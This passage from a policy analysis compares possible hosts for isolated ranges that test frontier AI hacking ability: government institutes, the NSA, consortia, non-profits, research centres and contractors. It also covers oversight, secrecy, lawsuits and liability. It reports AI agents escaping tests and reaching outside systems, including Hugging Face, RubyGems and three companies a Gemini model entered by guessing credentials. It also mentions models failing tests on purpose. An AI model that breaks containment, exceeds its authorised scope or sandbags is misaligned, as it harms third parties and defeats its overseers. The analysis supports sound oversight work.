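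Microsoft also wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to make that testing mandatory. The same reasoning counts against refusing to run tests in general. A model has a dangerous ability whether or not anyone measures it, and if a range refuses to test for it, the developer is left to release the model without knowing. Power companies would also lose the chance to fix the flaw that the agent found.

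The risk also starts well before release, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore calls for outside evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments of this kind with clear routes for escalating concerns. Embedded evaluators could also tell the people running a range what a model had done in training, which would reduce the guesswork in choosing a tier.

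Refusing tests could also drive developers away. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. OpenAI must have cooperated since then, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but access is still voluntary. A developer turned away by a range could run the same test in its own, less isolated environment.

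These are good arguments for testing what a model can already do, and they seem decisive for most tests in tiers 1 to 3. They are much weaker for training a closed model to attack, because the model wouldn't have that ability without the test. They also rest on the assumption that the only alternative to a dangerous test is ignorance. A range could refuse the test and treat the model as if it had failed, which would require the developer to protect it as though it could black out a power company. The developer, not the public, would then bear the burden of the uncertainty, and would have a reason to propose a safer test that might clear the model.

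That would sometimes be unfair, since a harmless model would face expensive restrictions just because nobody could test it safely. Someone would also need the power to impose those restrictions. Kelly's framework would come close to providing this by putting federal examiners inside the companies to check that safeguards match each model's risk, but Congress would have to create the examiners first.

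## Government institutes and security agencies as hosts

Governments have the authority to restrict an untested model, and they already employ many of the people who run these tests. But AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States can't compel a developer to do anything. In June 2026 the US government gave an intelligence agency the main role in testing models for hacking ability.

### AISI's position in Britain

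AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator", won't declare any model safe and won't be responsible for decisions to release one. Companies share information with it voluntarily. Therefore, even if AISI shows that a model takes over a hardened network every time, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer may still release the model.

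Companies have nevertheless let AISI test about 15 models a year, perhaps partly because a tester that can't block a release poses little risk to them. AISI is also well funded. In 2025 it put its budget at £66 million a year, roughly eight times what CAISI has now. But the September reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models showed how easily a company could end the arrangement.

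The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps AISI with security but is not in charge. It reviewed the design of Zero Energy and supported the changes AISI made after its July incident, while AISI runs the tests and publishes the results.

### CAISI and the June executive order

CAISI is in a similar position but has much less money. It is part of NIST, which made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In July, NIST also announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

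President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. For a developer that takes part, the framework should work roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model".
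2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether the model's hacking ability is above a classified threshold. The director consults other officials first.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, that will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

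The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the government sees it well before the public does. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use during this period. It also states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. NIST's only role is as one of the bodies consulted, and the order mentions neither CAISI nor a testing range.

The administration met its deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government was inviting companies to take part, not compelling them. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the tests were ready but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By the end of the month, the NSA wanted access to "all" models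 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Its deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

The tests may not be truly voluntary. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, a developer can decline the test but can't count on releasing its model afterwards.

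Testing every covered model would also take a lot of capacity. If five developers each finished six such models a year and offered the full 30 days for each, testers would face 900 days of testing a year and have to test two or three models at once on average. CAISI plans only eight rapid evaluation reports for 2027. Commenting on a proposal to require assessments before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that such a rule would be binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

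### The energy laboratories and joint testing

Three of the Department of Energy's national laboratories design and maintain America's nuclear weapons. They have guarded buildings, powerful computers and cleared staff who know which nuclear information is dangerous. There is also a precedent for sending them a model, since OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

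NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued three days after Executive Order 14409, tells the energy secretary and defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include joint testing, but that falls well short of an instruction to build a range.

The laboratories have worked with CAISI before. In November 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired a task force on national security testing whose members included ten energy laboratories and the NSA. Executive Order 14409 reversed the relationship between CAISI and the NSA, at least for hacking, since the NSA director now decides and the civilian side advises.

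In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Both institutes had access over a network, so the weights did not have to be moved. An air-gapped range would make joint testing harder, since foreign testers would have to travel to it and might not have the clearance to enter. A site inside an intelligence agency would presumably admit even fewer foreign testers.

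### What a government host can offer

Some tests need secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester has to know the answer, and nobody can lawfully give that answer to a private company without clearance. The same applies less strictly to hacking. An intelligence agency knows how foreign states break into networks and which methods they don't yet have, so it can tell whether a model would give those states anything new. AISI's founding paper therefore argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions.

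Governments also own suitable buildings. A site that already holds secrets has guards, vetted staff and rules about visitors' phones, which would give a testing range a head start towards SL5. It would still need new equipment to contain an AI agent. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

A government host has no model to sell, so it gains nothing directly from a reassuring score. According to AISI's founding paper, competition law and trade-secret concerns limit what AI companies can tell one another, and a public institute could act as a go-between. On a shared range, the host could then warn every developer about a way out of a sandbox without revealing whose agent found it. A consortium of developers would need careful legal arrangements to do the same.

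Public authority matters most after something goes wrong. If an agent on the range found a way to shut down power stations, a government could contact the companies that run them, help them repair the flaw and, if necessary, order them to fix it. The executive order provides for part of this through a clearinghouse that checks software flaws and coordinates repairs.

There is also a practical argument for government hosts. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that there are only about five frontier developers, and that the government might test their models faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. This argument is persuasive for a single range, which needs only one competent operator.

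### AISI's incident and the shortage of staff

AISI's July incident shows that a government institute can lose control of a test. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Irregular had failures too, so the summer's incidents give little reason to prefer another kind of host. AISI promptly published an account of the incident, but it did so by choice, and a security agency might keep a similar failure secret.

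Pay is harder to fix. AISI advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000, and the senior hacking specialists that CAISI plans to hire would earn less. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, so a government host is likely to lose people just as they become good at the work, sometimes to the companies whose models they were testing. An employee who hopes to join one of those companies may also be reluctant to annoy it.

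Public institutes can partly make up for lower pay by offering interesting work and hiring contractors to fill the remaining gaps. Few companies would let a specialist attack every leading model in turn, and AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps. The pay gap is also smaller for network engineers, guards and operators, whom a range needs more than people who can train a frontier model. But a range still needs a few people who can recognise when a model is failing deliberately, and developers want to hire the same people.

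Staffing is less of a problem for the NSA. Tens of thousands of people work at the Maryland compound that houses its headquarters, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models. That may be true of the US government today, but AISI, a civilian body, has built some of the hardest cyber ranges publicly known. The difference between CAISI and the NSA is therefore probably due more to money than to anything only an intelligence agency could do.

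### Secrecy and the Protect Democracy lawsuit

Under the executive order, the NSA director sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model has reached it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the NSA with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake.

AISI published the router error in Zero Energy along with the result, so readers can account for it. If a classified range had the same error, the NSA might designate a model as covered partly because of a badly configured router, and no outsider would know. A broken task that made a dangerous model look weak would be more harmful, and outsiders wouldn't know about that either.

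The order allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer might therefore spot an error that counted against its model, but it would have less reason to report an error in the model's favour.

The rules are secret as well as the tests. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach in August. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' ‘Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the suit's complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on the group's website,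 Allen (2026) objected that the executive branch was choosing, without outside oversight, which companies could release products and which customers could have them.

The government first sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, a critic of the AI industry, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal of 30 October. The government withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all:

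- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an order on AI security, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early

It cited national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege, among other grounds. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

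A range has to keep its tasks and any unrepaired flaws secret, but that is little reason to withhold its rules. A host could publish who makes decisions, which kinds of test it runs, how many it has run, and how it handles incidents, without giving an attacker anything useful. AISI already publishes much of this.

An outside organisation with security clearance should run the tests themselves. Liu suggests that federally funded non-profit research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Involving these centres would take time from a 30-day window, but Liu thinks the delay would be manageable because they already have secure buildings and defence contracts. AISI could also serve as an outside tester. If it and the NSA tested the same model separately and disagreed, at least one of them would have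 to look for an error.

### A host that might want the capability

An intelligence agency breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, and the flaws, transcripts and attack-trained models left over from a range's tests would help it do that. An agency that hosted a range would have a reason to keep this material, to ask for tests that produced more of it and to judge a model by how useful it was for the agency's own operations.

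The order calls for limits on how the government may use a developer's model during the 30 days, but the framework that would contain them is one of the withheld documents. NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to make the best frontier models widely available to their own staff. It is not improper for a government to use AI for defence, but this means the NSA could be both a model's examiner and one of its customers.

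The NSA has faced this conflict before. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and the NSA provides the secretariat under the process's 2017 charter. The NSA reportedly used an attack on Windows for more than five years. The attack was one of its most dangerous tools, but the agency's secure buildings did not prevent an unknown group from stealing it. The group published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had repaired the flaw. In May, criminals used the attack to spread the WannaCry software to computers that had not been updated, which disrupted hospitals across England.

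More recent evidence favours the NSA. VandeHei reports that AI companies told the NSA and CAISI during 2026 that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The NSA also warned the public and told companies how to move to stronger encryption, which will make its own spying harder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the warning as urging "immediate" action. In this case the NSA seems to have put defence first, even though it specialises in code-breaking and so had a reason to want the method for itself.

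One case doesn't show how the agency would treat a flaw that only it knew about. The remedy is a rule, agreed before the test, on who keeps the findings and the model. It could require the range to report every flaw to the manufacturer by default, erase the model afterward, and get approval from outside the agency for any exception. The rule would be easier to enforce if another organization ran the site, because the agency would then have to ask for the material and could be refused.

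### Political control

Elected governments can change an institute's work, and the British and American governments have both done so. AISI's founding paper listed discrimination, disinformation and effects on democracy among its priorities. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias. In the United States, President Trump rescinded the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service describes a continuing shift in policy from AI safety to security.

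Both countries kept testing hacking ability through these changes, so a range for such tests is probably less likely to be cut than most of an institute's work. Autonomy evaluations may be more likely to be cut, because they concern models escaping human control, which some politicians have treated as less serious than foreign hackers.

Favouritism is a greater danger than a change of subject. A government that ran the only range could let one company test early and make its rival wait weeks. Allen accuses the administration of already using regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and of retaliating against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, so this is one side's account, but a company would have to consider it when deciding whether to hand over its weights.

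Control of the testing has also moved closer to the president. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

A law could set out the range's purpose, require it to publish the order in which it takes bookings, and give developers a right of appeal. This wouldn't stop a president from pressuring the person in charge, but it would make the pressure easier to see. A private host would also face some pressure, since it would probably depend on government contracts.

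### A civilian institute or a security agency

Suppose an agent on the range finds an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use. A civilian institute can do little with the flaw except tell the manufacturer, and it can later publish how often its tests find such flaws. A security agency is better placed to know whether a foreign state already uses the flaw, which might save the hospitals time. But the agency also has to decide whether to keep the flaw secret for its own use, and the hospitals may never learn that it considered doing so.

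The NSA would be better than CAISI at imitating a state attacker, vetting staff and catching spies. CAISI would find it easier to publish results, admit foreign and academic testers, and persuade a developer that its model was there only for a test. The NSA could provide most of its expertise to a site it didn't run, as the National Cyber Security Centre does for AISI. It would be harder to make an NSA site open, because outsiders can't check a site they aren't allowed to know about.

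A civilian institute therefore looks like the better government host for most tests on a range, with a security agency supplying threat information and trying to break into the site. Tests that need nuclear secrets belong at an energy laboratory. But in the United States, CAISI can't afford a site on anything like its present budget. Until Congress pays for one, ending the NSA's testing would realistically mean less testing, so it makes sense to add outside assessors and published rules to the NSA's arrangement while building up CAISI.

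### What the bills in Congress would change

Three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main power over models | Status on 4 December 2026 |
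|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised text published, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release | Introduced in the Senate, not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release | Discussion draft |

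The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the 23 July version, which placed the strictest requirements on the largest developers and would have replaced differing state rules with national ones. That version already included independent audits and incident reports. Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, has not formally joined the revised bill.

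The SAFE AI Act would change government testing the most. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would partly address Hobbhahn's worry about damage done during training. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The commerce secretary could start issuing emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

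None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the next one.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions no testing range in any of the three, either one the government would build or one developers would have to use. The SAFE AI Act might reduce demand for a range, because its evaluators would work inside the companies, presumably on company machines. Those machines would need the same isolation as a range, and a regulator with the power to set safety standards could require it.

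The other two bills would probably increase demand for a shared site, because independent testers would need somewhere to run their most dangerous tests and few could afford their own secure building. Without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

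## Consortia, contractors and developers as hosts

The White House wants developers to hire external auditors, who will need machines to work on, and developers own most of the suitable ones. A company could keep hosting its own dangerous tests or pass them to an industry consortium, a non-profit evaluator or a contractor. These hosts differ in who pays them and who could sue them after an accident, which affects how carefully they test and what they publish.

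### Developers testing in-house

A developer pays for its own tests and can start one on the day a new version of a model exists, without moving the weights or negotiating access. Its staff know how they trained the model and have enough processors to attack their own environment with their strongest models, as OpenAI did after the summer. No other host can look for dangerous behaviour this early, which is a serious advantage if Hobbhahn is right about damage done during training.

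A developer also has good reason to prevent escapes, because it pays the clean-up and legal costs. It has less reason to want an accurate score, because a high score for hacking ability may bring expensive restrictions and delay the model's release.

The record on containment is also poor, and another incident came to light in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported Google's disclosure that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it believed were in scope.

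Outside evaluators working inside the company could make the scores more trustworthy. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but that people question the field's independence. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, or do other significant business with them.

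These conditions still allow a flat fee, and an evaluator on a flat fee may want next year's contract. They also don't change who runs the network, so an embedded evaluator who can read every log may still have no power to stop a run.

### An industry consortium

No consortium is known to have built a shared range for dangerous AI tests, or to have publicly proposed one.

The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which its members fund. It runs a safety fund and an information-sharing programme, and it publishes guidance on evaluations. Its cyber group works on shared threat models, tests and risk thresholds, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*. None of this work involves a testing site. When Meserole (2026), who heads the Forum, testified about AI security in June, he relied partly on a model's success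 on a cyber range that AISI, a government body, had developed.

A newer body might come closer. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) described a plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that reporting, said the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the job and wanted to add more tests to those it already runs.

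SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews its rules. Without an equivalent regulator above it, SAFA would copy FINRA's self-regulation without the government oversight.

A consortium range would still have advantages. Engineers from several companies have now dealt with escaping agents, and they could pool what they learned. Members could also agree once, in the membership contract, on access terms that would apply to each new model, without waiting for Congress to act.

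Member control is the main drawback. Each company on the board would expect its own model to be subject to the range's rules within months, so each would have a reason to keep them mild. They might be stricter with outsiders. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments, and that some in the industry fear the standards will become a barrier to entry.

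Members would also be reluctant to publish bad results. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and keeps the ratings confidential. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to their peers. The public can tolerate it because a government regulator has its own inspectors and can shut a plant down, but an AI consortium would have no comparable regulator.

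Antitrust law limits what a consortium could do with its results. Competitors may not agree to restrict what they sell, so a joint promise to hold back any model above a certain score could be illegal even if the motive was safety. Excluding a rival from the range could also be illegal if customers came to expect the range's certificate. A 1984 American law reduces the risk for joint research. Companies that notify the government of their venture face only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust case, and courts must weigh the venture's benefits. A consortium could therefore probably test models and share escape routes, but it would be safer to leave release decisions to each developer or to a regulator.

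### Non-profit evaluators

METR has been funded mainly by donations. It has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It sells no models and does not depend on favorable results. Its part in the Hugging Face investigation also showed that it has the necessary skill.

METR does not have a site, or the money for one. It announced a grant of about $17 million in 2024, which was large for an organisation of its kind, but the Federation of American Scientists' lowest estimate for running CAISI+ was $67 million a year. METR also works by invitation, so although OpenAI let METR's investigators in, another company could refuse.

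Independence from developers can also weaken gradually. 李 lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder, among the possible scientific advisers to SAFA, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. The open letter's conditions wouldn't obviously forbid such a role, but METR would then be judging companies its founder advised.

A non-profit like METR would be more useful as a tester or inspector on somebody else's range. Developers could even finance it safely if they paid into a common fund and an outside body assigned the evaluators. A company then couldn't reward a friendly evaluator by hiring it again.

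### Commercial range builders

SpecterOps, which worked on Zero Energy with AISI, sells ranges to governments and AI companies. Its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and full management of the machines. A customer could start testing much sooner than if it spent five months building its own target. However, these scenarios have known solutions, taken from attacks the company's experts have carried out for clients. This makes them better for comparing models than for finding a model's limit.

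SpecterOps describes its ranges as "a neutral, independently operated proving ground". This is plausible for comparisons between models, because SpecterOps has no model of its own to favour. It is less plausible for judging whether a customer's model is dangerous, because the customer pays for the test and can negotiate its length and what the report may include. Under the open letter's conditions, a range builder that also sold other security services to a developer might not qualify as an independent evaluator.

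Another risk is that a contractor and its customers disagree about how isolated the tests should be, as may have happened with Irregular's open internet connection. A contractor that ran a whole range would need a contract that specified the isolation required, including who may open a connection.

Alspach reports that World Wide Technology, a large technology reseller, lets customers try AI hacking tools at its Advanced Technology Center without exposing their live systems. This helps customers decide what to buy, and the reseller presumably hopes to make sales as a result. Holding an unreleased model that lacks safeguards would require much stronger protection.

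### Research centres that work for the government

An FFRDC, or federally funded research and development center, is a non-profit contractor that works mainly for government sponsors. Liu's October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department designate some of these centres to assess the standards by which the government tests frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Liu named four:

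- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to run the Cyber Grand Challenge
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Liu compares this arrangement, in which the agencies still make the final decision, to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services after outside assessors examine them. The FFRDC version would be more independent in one respect, because the government would pay the research centres, whereas a cloud company normally hires and pays its own FedRAMP assessor.

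Liu argues that because the centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, the centres don't depend on developers' money and "hold no stake" in whether the government designates a model as covered. The claim about money is mostly right, since a centre funded by defence contracts has little to fear from displeasing an AI company. But the centres are not completely separate from developers. In 2024, staff of the Software Engineering Institute and OpenAI jointly published recommendations on how to test language models for cybersecurity.

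The second half doesn't follow, because a centre can have a stake through its sponsor. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so the centre would be criticising its own funder if it found fault with the threshold for covered models. The other three centres work for the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. Liu presents the centres' existing relationships with these agencies as an advantage. They do help with clearances and secure buildings, but they are a problem for independence. A centre might also gain work if the government designated more models, since each one could need an assessment.

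The proposal would still be better than no outside check on the threshold. It would work better if the NSA did not sponsor the assessor and if the assessor's objections also went to a body outside the Defense Department, such as NIST or a congressional committee. The government could publish how often the assessor had disagreed without revealing secrets about any model.

Liu asks the centres to assess standards, not to host a range, but their security and long experience with government tests make them better prepared to host one than most alternatives. They would be weaker at drawing out what a frontier model can do, and would have to hire or borrow people for that.

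### The law on unauthorised access

Every host needs legal authority to attack its targets. The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A range that owns its targets can authorise the attacks itself.

The difficulty begins when an agent reaches somebody else's machine. A court can't convict an agent, so it would have to ask what the people running it intended. KQED noted that OpenAI told its models to hack, but "They were not told to leave the building", which makes intent hard to prove. Britain's Computer Misuse Act similarly requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. These laws are therefore a weak deterrent to a host that is merely careless, though they would be a stronger one to a host that watched its agents attack a stranger and let them continue.

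The American law also exempts lawfully authorised work by intelligence and law enforcement agencies. That might protect the NSA, but CAISI, METR and OpenAI could not rely on it.

### California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry

Other laws don't require proof that anyone meant to break in. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and later incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions, and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

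Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That may be true, but it is an awkward defence against a claim that the harm was foreseeable. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

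One of California's complaints is that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments. AISI and CAISI also test models that way, for good reasons. If courts treated the practice as wrong in itself, capability testing would become legally risky for everyone. A more sensible rule would give a tester who removes safeguards a greater duty to contain the model. Under that rule, a developer could show that it had taken the danger seriously by using an air-gapped range, and would have to explain why if it had ignored one that was available.

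Other officials are also seeking information from AI developers. Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that has demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

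The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company's promises about its testing can matter as much as the testing. The FTC's authority generally doesn't extend to genuine charities, but the Supreme Court held in 1999 that it covers a non-profit association that brings its members substantial economic benefits. An AI consortium might fit that description.

### Whether the EU's research exemption applies

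In Europe, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers these tests at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines that as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The European Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed out that the Act is a product law built around placing products on the market. It is therefore unclear how the Act applies to an unreleased model.

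*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a possible way around the exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies would then be in breach because of the poor assessment rather than the test itself. In early December, the Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

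The exemption looks weakest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial model, and strongest for OpenAI's unreleased research model. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its agents escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. This suggests the Commission believes the reporting duty covers tests. Any duties fall on the company that provides the model, so a developer probably couldn't avoid them by sending the model to a contractor's range.

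### Who pays when several companies share a site

Suppose an agent escapes from a shared range and does $100 million of damage. A court assigns 60% of the fault to the operator for leaving a connection open, 30% to the developer for hiding earlier signs of trouble, and 10% to the contractor that built the target. The operator is a non-profit with $10 million.

If each party owes only its own share, the victims collect 10 + 30 + 10 = $50 million, half their losses. If the law lets them recover everything from any party at fault, they can collect the missing $50 million from the developer, which then pays $80 million although it bears only 30% of the fault. American states differ on which rule applies. The first rule gives developers a reason to use a host with no money, while the second gives them a reason to check that the host is careful and insured.

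Companies that only used the same site in other weeks would normally not be liable. But members of a consortium might have voted on the rules that allowed the connection, so a victim could try to sue all of them over one member's model. Companies with a lot of money might therefore hesitate to join.

A government host is harder to sue. The US government accepts liability for some negligence by its employees, but generally not for negligence by its contractors. It also doesn't accept liability for its employees' policy judgments, which might include a decision like AISI's to leave internet access open. These limits protect public money, but they could leave a victim without compensation.

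Rocket launches offer a better precedent. American law requires a licensed launch company to cover claims from the public up to the probable maximum loss, with a limit of $500 million. The insurance must also protect its contractors and customers, and the participants waive most claims against one another. A range could use the same arrangement, so that victims would know whom to claim against and the policy would be large enough to pay them. But insurers have little experience with escaped agents and might charge a great deal or refuse to cover them.

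### Comparing the hosts

| Host | Independence | Security | Skill | Speed | Openness | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low, since it sells the model | Weights stay put; poor record of containment | High | Fastest | Its own choice | Exposed to suits, usually able to pay |
| Industry consortium | Low if members set the rules | Untested | High if members lend staff | Fast once members agree | Probably low | May spread to members |
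| Non-profit evaluator | High, but needs developers' permission | No secure site | High, with few staff | Depends on invitations | High | Little money for victims |
| FFRDC | High towards developers, low towards its sponsor | Strong | Good on networks, less on frontier models | Moderate | Limited by secrecy | Depends on its government contract |
| Commercial range builder | Depends on its customers | Varies | High at building targets | Fast | Customer decides | Depends on contract and insurance |
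| Civilian institute | High, with some political risk | Moderate | High at AISI; CAISI is short of staff | Moderate | High at AISI | Partly protected from suits |
| Security agency | May want the capability itself | Strongest | High at hacking | Fast if developers cooperate | Lowest | Hardest to sue |

The ratings are judgements, and those for the consortium are mostly guesses because no consortium has run a range. For the few tests that need a dedicated site, independence and openness seem to matter more than speed, because a fast result that nobody trusts would not settle whether to release a model. A developer should still do the early tests, when speed matters more.

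### Mixed designs

A government can own a site without running it. Contractors operate most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. For an AI range, a civilian institute could own the building, approve the tests and publish the results, while a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) ran the machines. Commercial builders could compete to supply new targets, and METR or another non-profit could check the scores. The NSA could test the site's security by trying to break in, but would have no right to keep what the tests produced.

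This would combine the FFRDC's security with the institute's openness, and it would separate the people who run a test from those who approve it. It would also create more gaps between organisations. The operator might play down a mistake to get its contract renewed, so alarms and logs should go directly to the institute. The contract would have to name who is responsible for each connection and for compensating victims.

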